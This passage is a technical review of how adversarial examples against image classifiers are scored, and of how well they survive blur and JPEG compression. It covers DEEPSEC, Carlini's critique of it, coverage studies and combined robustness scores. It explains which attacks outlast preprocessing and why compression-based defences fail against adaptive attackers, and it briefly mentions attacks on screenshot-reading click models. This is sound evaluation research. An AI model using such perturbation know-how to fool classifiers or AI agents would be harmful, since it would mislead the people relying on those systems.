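| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely-class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Each experiment used about 100 pictures, and d includes only those on which the attack had succeeded, so differences of a few points mean little. But larger perturbations clearly tended to survive better. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps find subtler perturbations, which a camera is more likely to erase.

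### Survival rates

For an untargeted attack, the blur and compression survival rates share one formula:

untargeted survival rate = (examples mislabelled both before and after processing) / (examples mislabelled before processing)

For a targeted attack, the classifier has to give the attacker's chosen label both times:

targeted survival rate = (examples given the target label both before and after processing) / (examples given the target label before processing)

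Suppose an attack makes a classifier label 100 pictures of dogs as airplanes. After blurring, the classifier labels 40 as airplanes, 35 as dogs and 25 as something else. The targeted survival rate is 40%, and the untargeted survival rate is 65% because it also counts the 25 other wrong labels.

The destruction rate d here is 35%, so the untargeted survival rate is 1 − d, or 65%. The two rates always add up to 1 if the classifier labelled every original correctly, as it did in DEEPSEC's experiments. But some later definitions leave out that condition. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives only the untargeted form, and its formula counts every mislabelled example, including those whose originals the classifier already got wrong.

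The difference can be large. Suppose a classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 originals, and an attack succeeds on 400 of the other 800. If the 200 stay wrong after the attack, 600 examples are mislabelled. If blur then leaves 100 of the attack's 400 successes and 180 of the original 200 errors mislabelled, the survival rate by Yang and colleagues' formula is 280/600, or 47%, while 1 − d is 100/400, or 25%.

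### DEEPSEC's results on CIFAR-10

Ling and colleagues separately applied two mild transformations to their CIFAR-10 adversarial examples, a blur with a radius of 0.5 and Guetzli compression at quality 90. If the radius is defined as in Pillow, it corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

| Attack | Blur survival rate | Compression survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.942 | 0.932 |
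| DeepFool | 0.064 | 0.226 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 20 | 0.736 | 0.049 |

Blur and compression barely reduced the success of the fixed-budget attacks, PGD and FGSM. Nearly all the examples from minimum-distance attacks stopped working, although Carlini-Wagner examples made with a high confidence setting survived blur. A minimum-distance attack stops just past the class boundary, so even a slight change to the image can move it back across.

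Small differences in the table are not reliable. With at most 1,000 examples, the standard error of FGSM's rates is at least 0.7 percentage points, so the difference between 0.942 and 0.932 could be due to chance. Carlini also points out that DEEPSEC gives no error bars. When he ran its FGSM code 16 times, the attack's success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the set of examples available for a survival test could vary considerably between runs. Neither problem could explain the large gap between PGD and DeepFool.

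### The confidence margin

DEEPSEC also includes a measure that needs no blurring or compression. The confidence margin, published as "Noise Tolerance Estimation" (NTE), is the probability of the wrong label minus the probability of the next most likely label, averaged over successful examples:

NTE = (1/n) · Σ [P(wrong label) − highest P among the other labels]

If a classifier gives "airplane" 0.70 and "dog" 0.20, the margin is 0.50. An example with a larger margin is expected to tolerate more noise before its label changes. Ling and colleagues cite *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which presents an attack designed to maximise this tolerance while keeping the changes hard to see.

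The Carlini-Wagner attack controls the margin indirectly through κ, the required logit lead. In a ten-class network, a logit lead of 5 gives a margin of at least 0.936, and a lead of 10 gives at least 0.9995. Since the margin can't exceed 1, it barely changes between κ = 10 and κ = 20, even though the required lead doubles. The logit lead would therefore be more useful than the margin for comparing very confident examples.

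A larger lead helps an adversarial example survive blur because the perturbation can lose some of its effect and still change the label. Suppose the correct class's logit starts 10 above the target's. The perturbation has to shift the difference by 10 at κ = 0 and by 30 at κ = 20. If blur leaves 60% of each shift, the shifts become 6 and 18. The κ = 0 example is then 4 short of the boundary and gets its correct label back, while the κ = 20 example is still 8 past it.

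In this example, a picture made with κ = 20 stays adversarial as long as more than a third of the shift remains. Real networks are not linear, and blur also changes the original picture, so the calculation explains only the direction of the result. Still, in common software, blur at σ = 0.5 leaves even a checkerboard pattern with roughly a third of its amplitude, and coarser patterns with more. This fits the rise in blur survival from 0.009 to 0.736.

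A high margin does not guarantee that an adversarial example will survive. In a second photography experiment, Kurakin and colleagues used only adversarial pictures that the network misclassified with a probability of at least 0.8. At ε = 16, the destruction rate for FGSM fell from 12.5% in the first experiment to 5.1%, but it rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for BIM and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. They suggest that attacks with many steps often reach high confidence through finely matched pixel changes, which the camera then disrupts.

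An attack can also look for perturbations that don't depend on such fine matching. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks designed to find examples that still work after Gaussian noise is added. These examples were made on one network, DenseNet-121, and tested on another, ResNet-34. They had much lower destruction rates than ordinary ones under noise, blur and JPEG compression, even though they had been optimised only against noise.

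### Perturbation size and rounding steps

Raising κ to 20 barely increased survival under compression, from 0.023 to 0.049. A likely reason is that JPEG rounds small changes away completely, while blur only weakens them.

A CIFAR-10 image has three colour channels of 16 blocks each, which gives 3,072 DCT coefficients. Suppose a minimum-distance attack finds a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.112, less than a quarter of the usual limit. On the 0-to-255 scale, its norm is 0.112 × 255, or 28.6. The DCT preserves L2 norms, so if the perturbation is spread evenly, each coefficient changes by 28.6/√3,072, or about 0.5 grey levels. For DEEPSEC's FGSM examples, with an L2 norm of 5.423, the same calculation gives about 25 grey levels.

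At quality 90, the standard brightness table has steps of 2 or 3 for the coarsest patterns and about 20 for the finest. A coefficient in the middle of its rounding interval must change by half a step, or 1 to 1.5 levels for the coarsest patterns, before the stored value changes. A change of 0.5 is usually too small to do this, but a change of 25 is larger than almost any step in the table, so most of FGSM's perturbation should remain.

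Increasing κ makes the perturbation larger, but probably not enough for most of it to survive compression. Even a perturbation four times as large as the one in the example would change each coefficient by only about 2 levels, which could survive in the coarsest patterns but would mostly disappear from the others.

These are order-of-magnitude figures. If an attack concentrated the same perturbation in only 1% of the coefficients, each would change by about 5 levels, and many of these changes could survive. Converting red, green and blue to brightness and colour channels also changes the sizes somewhat.

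The more serious problem is that Guetzli chooses its own tables and sets further coefficients to zero. Under the vision model that Alakuijala and colleagues used, some areas of one landscape photograph could be rounded up to six times more coarsely than others. Checking the estimate for DEEPSEC's images would require reading the tables from the compressed files and counting the extra zeros.

Guetzli's developers ran into the same limit when they tried adjusting coefficients slightly to compensate for compression damage. The adjustments were usually smaller than the rounding steps, so the file could not store them.

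### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Ling and colleagues concluded that untargeted attacks produce more robust adversarial examples than targeted ones. Their survival rates don't establish this, because the two groups of attacks also differ in other ways.

DEEPSEC scores untargeted and targeted attacks by different rules. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool are untargeted in DEEPSEC, so their examples survive blurring if the classifier still gives any wrong label. The Carlini-Wagner attack is targeted, so its examples fail if the label changes from the target to another wrong one. In the example of the 100 dogs, this difference alone changed the survival rate from 65% to 40%. A fair comparison would apply the untargeted rule to both groups.

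The attacks' perturbations also differ greatly in size. FGSM's have an average L2 norm about 48 times the 0.112 in the rounding estimate. DeepFool is untargeted but makes small changes, and only 6.4% of its examples survived blur, compared with 73.6% for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 20. Perturbation size and confidence explain this difference better than whether the attack is targeted.

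Some survival rates are calculated from few examples. DEEPSEC includes a single-step version of the least-likely-class attack, which succeeded on only 134 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Any survival rate for this attack describes only those 134 images, which were probably the easiest to attack, and its standard error could be as high as 4.3 percentage points. Carlini objected to a related comparison in which this attack appeared stronger than the many-step version, although it is weaker. Ling and colleagues had tested defences against the 134 single-step examples and against all 1,000 from the many-step version.

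Kurakin and colleagues ran a better test. They scored every attack by the untargeted rule and gave each the same L-infinity limit. BIM and the least-likely-class attack also took the same number of steps of the same size. The least-likely-class attack, which is targeted, still did worse. At ε = 16, photographing destroyed 72.2% of its examples, compared with 40.4% of BIM's.

Ling and colleagues may therefore be right about some attacks, but this evidence comes from one unusually difficult choice of target. BIM can succeed by changing the predicted label from one breed of dog to another, and the two breeds may still be hard to tell apart in a slightly degraded photograph. The least-likely-class attack has to cause a much larger mistake. A targeted attack aimed at the second most likely label might survive about as well as an untargeted one.

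### Errors caused by the processing itself

An untargeted survival rate also includes errors that blur or compression would have caused without any attack. To identify how many there are, a tester needs to blur or compress the original pictures in the same way and count how many the classifier mislabels. DEEPSEC's survival rates lack this control.

Kurakin and colleagues also printed and photographed the original pictures. In the experiment with adversarial pictures that the network misclassified with high confidence, the network had labelled every original correctly before printing, so any error on a photographed original came from the printing and photography.

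| Attack | Originals mislabelled in photographs | Adversarial pictures mislabelled in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 16 | 18.2% | 94.9% |
| BIM, ε = 16 | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| Least-likely-class, ε = 16 | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Least-likely-class, ε = 4 | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| Least-likely-class, ε = 2 | 7.8% | 6.9% |

Photography accounts for only a small part of the survival rate for FGSM. In the last row, the 6.9% survival rate is no higher than the error rate on the originals, so there is no sign that the attack survived. Without the middle column, a reader would conclude that about one attack in fourteen had worked.

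The control matters even more under heavy compression. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026), JPEG compression at quality 25 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 80.10% to 66.29%, and that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 80.00% to 70.66%. Compression therefore made ResNet-50 misclassify at least 17% of the pictures it had labelled correctly, and the transformer at least 12%. Even if compression completely removed an attack's effect, the attack could still have a survival rate of 17% on ResNet-50.

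The simplest correction is to leave out every picture whose processed original is also mislabelled. If a study gives only the survival rate, s, and the error rate on processed originals, c, a tester can estimate the corrected survival rate as (s − c)/(1 − c). This assumes that any picture mislabelled after processing alone is also mislabelled when it is attacked and then processed. With s = 30% and c = 17%, the corrected rate is about 16%.

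Without a control, DeepFool's compression survival rate of 0.226 is hard to interpret. It is more than three times DeepFool's rate under blur and ten times the rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0, but Guetzli may have caused some of the errors by itself. Such errors would add much less to a targeted attack's rate. If the targets were chosen at random from the nine wrong labels in CIFAR-10, only about a ninth of the errors caused by compression would produce the target label. The lack of a control therefore also favours untargeted attacks in DEEPSEC's comparison.

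Evans and colleagues offer a geometric account of why compression can both cause errors and undo attacks. Compression discards information, which tends to move an ordinary image closer to a class boundary. If an attacker has already pushed an image across a boundary, compression may remove the attacker's fine changes and bring it back.

The order of compression and attack matters. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, FGSM at ε = 0.03 cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4%. When Evans and colleagues compressed the pictures before applying FGSM, accuracy fell to 8.5%. A survival rate covers only compression after the attack, so it can't be used to judge robustness against an attacker who can alter the compressed file.

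### Results on larger models

In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on 3,925 pictures from ten easy ImageNet classes. They report accuracy rather than survival rates, but dividing the error rate after compression by the error rate before it gives an upper limit on survival. The true rate may be lower because some errors after compression could be on pictures where the attack had failed.

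The table gives this limit for BIM at ε = 8/255, along with the error rate on compressed originals.

| JPEG quality | ResNet-50, survival at most | ResNet-50, errors on originals | ViT-B/16, survival at most | ViT-B/16, errors on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 88% | 0.2% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 75 | 18% | 0.3% | 98% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 0.3% | 85% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 0.8% |
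| 5 | 7.6% | 6.9% | 9.0% | 6.0% |

At quality 75, a common default, JPEG compression defeated most of the attacks on ResNet-50 and almost none of those on the transformer. The attack, its budget and the images were the same for both networks, so a survival rate measured on one network may not predict the rate on another well. The perturbations that fool the transformer may lie more in coarse patterns, which JPEG keeps, but Räber and colleagues didn't test this.

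Survival appears to rise again between quality 10 and quality 5, although the compression is stronger. The errors on originals rise at the same time, and at quality 5 they account for most of the survival rate on both networks. (Räber and colleagues used a differentiable approximation of JPEG, so their quality numbers may not match those of ordinary software exactly.)

The minimum-distance attacks did as badly as they had in DEEPSEC. At quality 25, at most 1% of the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool examples survived on either network, and the remaining errors were close to those on compressed originals. Räber and colleagues suggest that these attacks are easier to undo because they search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network.

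FGSM again had the highest survival rates, with limits of about 30% on ResNet-50 and 68% on the transformer at ε = 8/255. But before compression it had fooled ResNet-50 on only 7% of pictures, compared with 96% for BIM. After compression, the error rates on ResNet-50 were 2.1% for FGSM and 1.5% for BIM, so FGSM's much higher survival rate gave an attacker almost no advantage.

Whether an adversarial example survives compression can depend as much on the codec as on the attack. Räber and colleagues also tried two learned codecs, ELIC and HiFiC. On the transformer, at most 3.2% of the BIM examples survived ELIC and 1.6% HiFiC, compared with 44% for JPEG at quality 25. The learned codecs compressed the images more heavily, though, using about 0.14 bits per pixel for ELIC and 0.15 for HiFiC, roughly a fifth of JPEG's 0.78. Even so, they did little harm to the original images, on which error rates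 were below 1%.

Attacks that only query the classifier also differ widely in how often their examples survive. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested several of them on pictures of cats altered to get the label "dog". After JPEG compression, ECLIPSE and the L-infinity version of the Square Attack had similar survival rates, much higher than the rest. Very few examples from SimBA or its variant SimBA-DCT still worked. SimBA-DCT builds its perturbations from wave patterns like those that JPEG stores, so using such patterns is not enough for an attack to survive.

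That study uses a stricter definition of survival than DEEPSEC does. An example survives only if the classifier's confidence in the false label falls by less than 0.05. An image of a cat labelled "dog" with a confidence of 0.95 before compression and 0.85 after it would therefore count as a failure, although the classifier still mislabels it and DEEPSEC would count it as a success.

*MissClick* (2026) attacks models that do more than classify. They read a screenshot and an instruction and return the coordinates of the place to click. The test applied JPEG compression at quality 75 and, separately, Gaussian blur with σ = 1 and a kernel of size 3, which truncates the blur and reduces its actual standard deviation to about 0.74. The table shows the models' accuracy on ordinary screenshots, the control that DEEPSEC lacks.

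| Model | Unprocessed | After JPEG | After blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | 84.20% | 79.25% | 80.82% |
| UGround | 88.29% | 87.50% | 87.66% |

Targeted attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against either UGround or OS-Atlas after blur or JPEG compression. This rate counts all attacked screenshots, so it would understate the survival rate if many attacks had failed before processing. The attacks had not been optimised to withstand blur or compression. On ordinary screenshots, used as a control, UGround lost less than one point of accuracy, while OS-Atlas lost 3.4 points under blur and almost 5 under JPEG.

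## Using attack measurements to grade a model

Ling and colleagues designed ALDp, ASS and the two survival rates to compare attacks, but other researchers soon began using them to grade classifiers. Distances can grade a classifier if the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works. Survival rates are much less suitable, and published studies conflict on whether a high rate indicates a more or less robust model.

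### Neuron coverage and "model quality"

Programmers judge a set of software tests partly by code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) examined a proposed equivalent for neural networks. A network is made of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number for a given image. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output passes a threshold for at least one image in a test set. One stricter version counts the neurons that reach values that never occurred during training.

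In ordinary software, higher coverage tends to expose more bugs, and fixing them improves the program. Yan and colleagues tested whether raising coverage also improves neural networks, using eight trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They enlarged each training set in ten steps, each time adding 250 altered images that raised coverage. After each step they retrained the network and measured its "quality" with 11 metrics: the attack success rate, the average confidence in the wrong label and in the right one, ALDp in three norms, ASS, perturbation sensitivity distance, the confidence margin, and the blur and compression survival rates.

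Coverage rose as the training sets grew, but none of the 11 metrics rose or fell steadily. Yan and colleagues also computed Kendall's tau, a correlation from −1 to 1 that measures how similarly two lists are ordered. It stayed between −0.4 and 0.4. Across the coverage measures, it ranged from −0.1 to 0.3 for blur survival and from −0.3 to 0.3 for compression survival.

They also compared two ways of making training images, DeepHunter and PGD. DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, changes brightness, adds noise, blurs or rotates pictures, and uses coverage to decide which results to build on. PGD changes pictures by following the gradient of the network's loss. Each kind of training helped mainly against its own kind of change. Seven of the eight networks retrained on coverage-guided images had an accuracy of 0% to 1.1% under PGD. The eighth had failed to train properly and performed at chance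 level. Networks trained on PGD examples reached between 9.6% and 50.6% under PGD, but five of the eight became slightly worse on DeepHunter's images.

This study used distances more naturally, to check the altered images themselves. On MNIST, the average L-infinity distance between an altered image and its original was about 0.98 for DeepHunter and 0.3 for PGD. On CIFAR-10, it was above 3 for DeepHunter and 0.031 for PGD, which is the basis for Yan and colleagues' claim of a hundredfold gap. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, no L-infinity distance can exceed 1, so the two CIFAR-10 figures may be on different scales and the true gap smaller. Yan and colleagues also concede that L-infinity is a poor measure for rotated or shifted images.

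### The replication

Yang and colleagues repeated the work in 2022 with a deeper network and an extra dataset of larger satellite images. They too found that no quality metric improved steadily with coverage. For a more direct test, they retrained two groups of models on altered images that the current model mislabelled. The images used for the first group raised coverage, while those used for the second left it unchanged. If coverage matters, the first group should be better.

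The comparison between groups used the Mann-Whitney U test, which is based on how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if coverage made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Metric | p-value |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.245 |
| Confidence in the wrong label | 0.100 |
| Confidence in the right label | 0.487 |
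| ALDp, L0 | 0.079 |
| ALDp, L2 | 0.139 |
| ALDp, L-infinity | 0.188 |
| ASS | 0.206 |
| Perturbation sensitivity distance | 0.139 |
| Confidence margin | 0.079 |
| Blur survival rate | 0.139 |
| Compression survival rate | 0.245 |

None of the differences is significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that images that raise coverage are no more effective for improving a model, a somewhat stronger claim than the test supports. All 11 p-values match those of a one-sided test on two groups of 11 values each, so the samples were probably that small. With groups of that size, a result is significant only if one group scores higher in at least about 71% of all possible pairings. The p-values correspond to about 64% of pairings for blur and about 59% for compression, so the test could have missed a moderate effect on either survival rate.

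The test also assumes independent samples, but Yang and colleagues retrained each model from the one before it. A one-sided test requires deciding which direction counts as better. If a difference in either direction counts, the p-values double to about 0.28 for blur survival and 0.49 for compression survival.

### Which direction is better?

Yan and colleagues interpret the survival rates in two incompatible ways. When defining the metrics, they say that a higher rate means the adversarial examples are more robust, and that a fragile example shouldn't count as evidence against a model. But when reporting results, they take a higher rate to mean that the model is more robust. If robust adversarial examples count against a model, a larger share of them can't also count in its favour.

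The same problem affects several other metrics. The table compares the interpretation in their results with the one that follows from the definitions.

| When this is higher | The model is, in Yan and colleagues' results | The model is, going by the definition |
|---|---|---|
| ALDp | Less robust | More robust, if the attack looks for the smallest change |
| ASS | More robust | Less robust, on the same condition |
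| Confidence margin | More robust | Less robust |
| Blur or compression survival | More robust | Less robust, if equally many attacks succeeded |

In every row, Yan and colleagues call the model more robust when the result favors the attacker. A robust classifier should force an attacker to make larger and more visible changes, so its ALDp should be higher and its ASS lower. With a fixed-budget attack, neither measure is much use for judging the model.

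Guo and colleagues avoid part of the confusion by classing ALDp and ASS as properties of the test images, not of the model, and by leaving out the survival rates. They use the confidence margin to grade models, but they take a higher value to mean a more vulnerable model, the reverse of Yan and colleagues' interpretation. Their accuracy formulas are also inconsistent. They count wrong labels for white-box attacks, where the attacker has full access to the network, but right labels for black-box attacks, where the attacker has no such access, so a score of 90% means the model got 90% of the images wrong under a white-box attack but only 10% wrong under a black-box attack.

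The reversed directions don't overturn the main finding about coverage, because a curve that goes up and down has no steady trend whichever direction is better, and a correlation near zero stays near zero when its sign is flipped. The error would matter, though, to someone using these metrics to choose between two models.

### A higher survival rate with fewer working attacks

Even with the direction corrected, a survival rate is a poor grade for a model because it is calculated only over the attacks that succeeded. In a hypothetical example, someone attacks 1,000 images that two models both label correctly, then blurs them.

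| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled after the attack | 800 | 100 |
| Still mislabelled after blur | 400 | 80 |
| Blur survival rate | 50% | 80% |
| Share of all 1,000 images mislabelled after attack and blur | 40% | 8% |

Model B has the higher survival rate, but it is the better model both before and after blurring. This could easily happen in practice, because a defence may stop the fragile adversarial examples first, leaving a few strong ones that also withstand blur.

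The last row is better for comparing models because its denominator is the same for both. The tester should also report how many of the original images each model mislabels after blurring alone. ALDp, ASS and the confidence margin are also averages over successful attacks, so a defence that changes which attacks succeed can change all three without changing any image's distance to a class boundary.

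### Combining the metrics into one score

Some evaluation platforms merge many metrics into a single grade. In *CANARY*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a platform with 26 metrics and use it to score 15 ImageNet networks. They combine the measurements using item response theory, a method for scoring exams that estimates each student's ability from their answers to many questions. Here, networks take the place of students and metrics that of questions.

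The project's web page, *Canary Freamwork*, lists 13 metrics for attacks, 3 for models and 10 for defences, and marks the defence metrics as planned. The published results include several measures of visible change but no survival rate under blur or compression.

Item response theory assumes that all the questions measure one ability, that expected scores rise with this ability, and that answers are unrelated once ability is accounted for. Robustness metrics fit these assumptions badly. An attack's L2 distance and its structural similarity come from the same perturbation, so they move together for reasons unrelated to the model. A larger distance is a good sign for some attacks but not for others. Accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack aren't obviously the same ability.

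The scores can therefore conflict with the simplest measure of an attack, its success rate. The table gives results for white-box attacks, with scores from 0 for the least robust network to 1 for the most robust.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Images mislabelled under attack | CANARY score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.0% | 82.1% | 1.00 |
| Inception V3 | 79.1% | 90.3% | 0.99 |
| ViT | 73.9% | 86.8% | 0.76 |
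| DenseNet | 78.8% | 96.1% | 0.67 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.0% | 91.6% | 0.31 |

ConvNeXt is more accurate than DenseNet on clean images and resists more attacks, but it scores only 0.31 to DenseNet's 0.67. The attacks changed DenseNet's images somewhat more visibly by two of the platform's similarity measures, and this may have raised its score. Trading some accuracy and resistance for attacks that are easier to see could be reasonable for some purposes, but a user who sees only the two scores won't know about the trade.

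Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CMMR*, use a weighted sum instead. The weights are 0.49 for accuracy under attack, 0.12 each for ASS, PSNR and mean squared error, 0.07 for average L2 distance and 0.08 for a balancing term. For a single image, PSNR, mean squared error and L2 distance can each be calculated from the others, so the sum counts the size of the perturbation three times, with a total weight of 0.31. Their L2 distance also differs from the usual ALDp because they don't divide by the norm of the original image.

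The weights come from a formula that favours metrics whose values vary more. Liu, Zhang and colleagues apply it to results at 20 attack budgets, so a metric gains weight if it changes a lot as the attacker's budget grows. How much a metric changes with the budget has no clear connection to how informative it is about a model. They observe that L2 distance rises almost in a straight line with the budget, as expected if the budget determines it.

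Liu, Zhang and colleagues finally average the score over four attacks, assuming that each is equally likely. All four are FGSM or multi-step attacks related to it. They criticise DEEPSEC for grading defences by an average instead of by the most effective attack, but their own method does much the same.

A single score also hides changes in ranking. Dong and colleagues found that changing the attack's configuration can change which of two models is more robust, so they recommend reporting curves. The *Evaluation Metrics* guide for HEART, a software library for testing models, similarly advises showing a model's performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the perturbation size or the number of queries.

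### Average and worst case

Average accuracy suits corruptions such as fog and blur, because nobody chooses which images they affect, but an attacker will choose whatever works. Suppose a defence keeps 95% accuracy under nine attacks and 0% under the tenth. Its average is 85.5%, but anyone who knows about the tenth attack can defeat it every time.

Taking the lowest of the ten accuracies is better but can still overstate a model's robustness. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. The strict test counts an image as correctly labelled only if every attack fails.

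One of the main criticisms in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) is that DEEPSEC compares defences by their average accuracy over all attacks. By that measure, a simple form of adversarial training ranked as the best defence on CIFAR-10, but earlier work that attacked the defences directly had found it weaker than the PGD-based training of Mądry and colleagues.

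DEEPSEC's averages also mix threat models, which are rules about what the attacker may do. Carlini explains that a 60% score would mean that an attacker who picks a norm at random (50% L-infinity, 45% L2, 5% L0), and then a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. DEEPSEC also tested many of the defences outside their claimed scope, which covered only one norm up to a stated limit.

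### Other flaws in DEEPSEC's tests

Carlini's most serious objection to DEEPSEC is that Ling and colleagues tested defences by creating adversarial examples on an undefended network and showing the same images to each defended one. This measures whether attacks transfer from one network to another, but not how well a defence withstands a direct attack.

He had already raised this on GitHub, the site that hosts DEEPSEC's code, in a February 2019 post titled *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. In it, he imagined a new computer chip that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. All existing malware would fail on the chip, but it would be no more secure, since attackers could rewrite their programs for it.

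He also found the attack budgets too large. DEEPSEC allowed L-infinity changes of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual limit, and used budgets as high as 0.6 elsewhere. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, because every brightness between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of the middle. The picture then no longer shows the object, so a network that fails to name it hasn't made a mistake.

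Several attacks were weaker in DEEPSEC's code than they should have been. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported success rates of 30.4% for FGSM and 82.4% for PGD. Carlini's implementation of FGSM reached 66% on DEEPSEC's network, and earlier work had reported 100% for PGD. Carlini found at least one significant flaw in each of the four attacks and one defence he examined. The defence was PGD-based adversarial training, which DEEPSEC ran with the wrong loss function, too small a network and 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

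On MNIST, attackers with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than attackers with a budget of 0.2. This should have been a warning sign, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a competent attack can't do worse with it.

The missing error bars also make it hard to compare attacks. If two attacks both varied as much as FGSM did in Carlini's 16 runs, where the standard deviation was 6.8 points, a gap of less than about 19 points between single runs of each could easily be due to chance.

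### DEEPSEC's reply

The owner of the DEEPSEC repository, posting as ryderling, replied that the work had stated its scope, a "non-adaptive" setting in which the attacker knows everything about the original network but is unaware of any defence. Ryderling added that testing with an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best one. Users could attack most of the defended networks directly by loading the defended model's file in place of the original.

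Carlini replied that security researchers had long ago settled on adaptive attacks as the test of robustness, but that his main complaint was about presentation. DEEPSEC stated its restriction to transfer attacks in the second section, but its general claims, such as that the defences were "more or less effective", did not mention it. He proposed adding "transfer-only" to several of these claims. A speaker at a security conference had already cited DEEPSEC as evidence that existing defences work against attackers with full access.

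The point about skill is correct, but it doesn't help DEEPSEC much. Any attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, and leaving out attacks on the defended network makes that limit looser. The remark about swapping model files also suggests that a direct, non-adaptive test would have been possible for most of the defences. Carlini points out in his critique that even a non-adaptive white-box test requires running the attack on the defended network.

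### Which objections affect the distance and survival measures

Carlini advised readers to ignore DEEPSEC's defence results except as evidence about transfer. The attack measures are more trustworthy because Ling and colleagues intended to compute them on an undefended network.

| Objection | ALDp, ASS and survival rates | Defence results |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks built on an undefended model | Not affected | Affected |
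| Averages over several attacks | Not affected, because each attack has its own row | Affected |
| Averages over several norms | Not affected | Affected |
| Attacks scored in norms they weren't built for | Distances affected | Affected |
| Oversized budgets | Affected | Affected |
| Faulty attack code | Affected | Affected |
| Faulty adversarial training | Not affected | Affected |
| No error bars | Affected | Affected |

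Oversized budgets distort the attack measures by raising ALDp, lowering ASS and probably raising survival, since larger perturbations are harder to blur or compress away. The high blur survival rate of DEEPSEC's FGSM examples, for instance, would probably be lower at the usual budget of 8/255.

The effect of faulty code is harder to predict. Correct code would probably succeed on more images, including harder ones, and could raise or lower a survival rate. None of this affects the formulas, which other researchers can apply to well-tested attacks.

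DEEPSEC's survival rates also have a limit that Carlini's critique doesn't cover. The attacks didn't account for the blur or compression applied afterward, so the rates measure how well ordinary adversarial examples survive these changes, but not how well examples designed to survive them would.

### Blur and compression as defences

If blur or compression removes many adversarial examples, a defender might apply it to every image before classification. This takes little computation and can work without retraining the network. In 2016, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy reported in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* that JPEG often recovered much of the accuracy lost to small FGSM perturbations, but not to larger ones. This is consistent with JPEG's rounding, which tends to remove small changes and preserve large ones.

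Chuan Guo and colleagues (2018) tested JPEG and several other kinds of processing in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. (This is a different Guo from the one behind the 23-metric framework.) Some of the methods stopped a large share of strong attacks, especially when the network had also trained on processed images, but JPEG was not the most effective method.

Later the same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined a group of published defences, including this one, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, largely removed the benefit. Many of the defences had made damaging perturbations harder for standard attacks to find but had not eliminated them. Carlini made the same point on GitHub, writing that inventors had believed many defences secure because the defences either had no usable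 gradient or hid it.

The pattern has recurred with compression. Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite a re-examination of SHIELD, a JPEG-based defence, as one example of a defence whose original evaluation turned out to be wrong or incomplete.

Current evidence suggests that the effect of compression depends mostly on what the attacker knows. Compression often helps against attacks that don't account for image processing, as in *MissClick* and in Räber and colleagues' tests. However, the benefit varies greatly between networks, and strong compression lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

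An attacker who knows about the processing is a much harder test, and there is little reason to expect ordinary blur or JPEG to withstand one. Learned codecs may do better. Räber and colleagues reported in 2025 that their codec remained useful even when the attacker had access to it. That is encouraging, but adaptive attacks have overturned similar results before, so the codec needs testing by people who are trying to break it.

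Some attackers can only send images to a system and see its answers. Dong and colleagues found that defences with a random element held up better against this kind of attack. A fixed blur or JPEG setting has no random element, so varying the setting at random might help against these attacks, though Dong and colleagues tested randomised defences in general.

Adversarial training has a better record against attackers with full access. Guo and colleagues describe it as the most effective of the widely studied defences, and Dong and colleagues found that its benefit can extend to threat models other than the one used in training. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so a tester can attack the defended network directly with ordinary gradient methods. If a defender also compresses images before they reach the classifier, the tester has to attack the compression and classifier together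 to measure the system's robustness.
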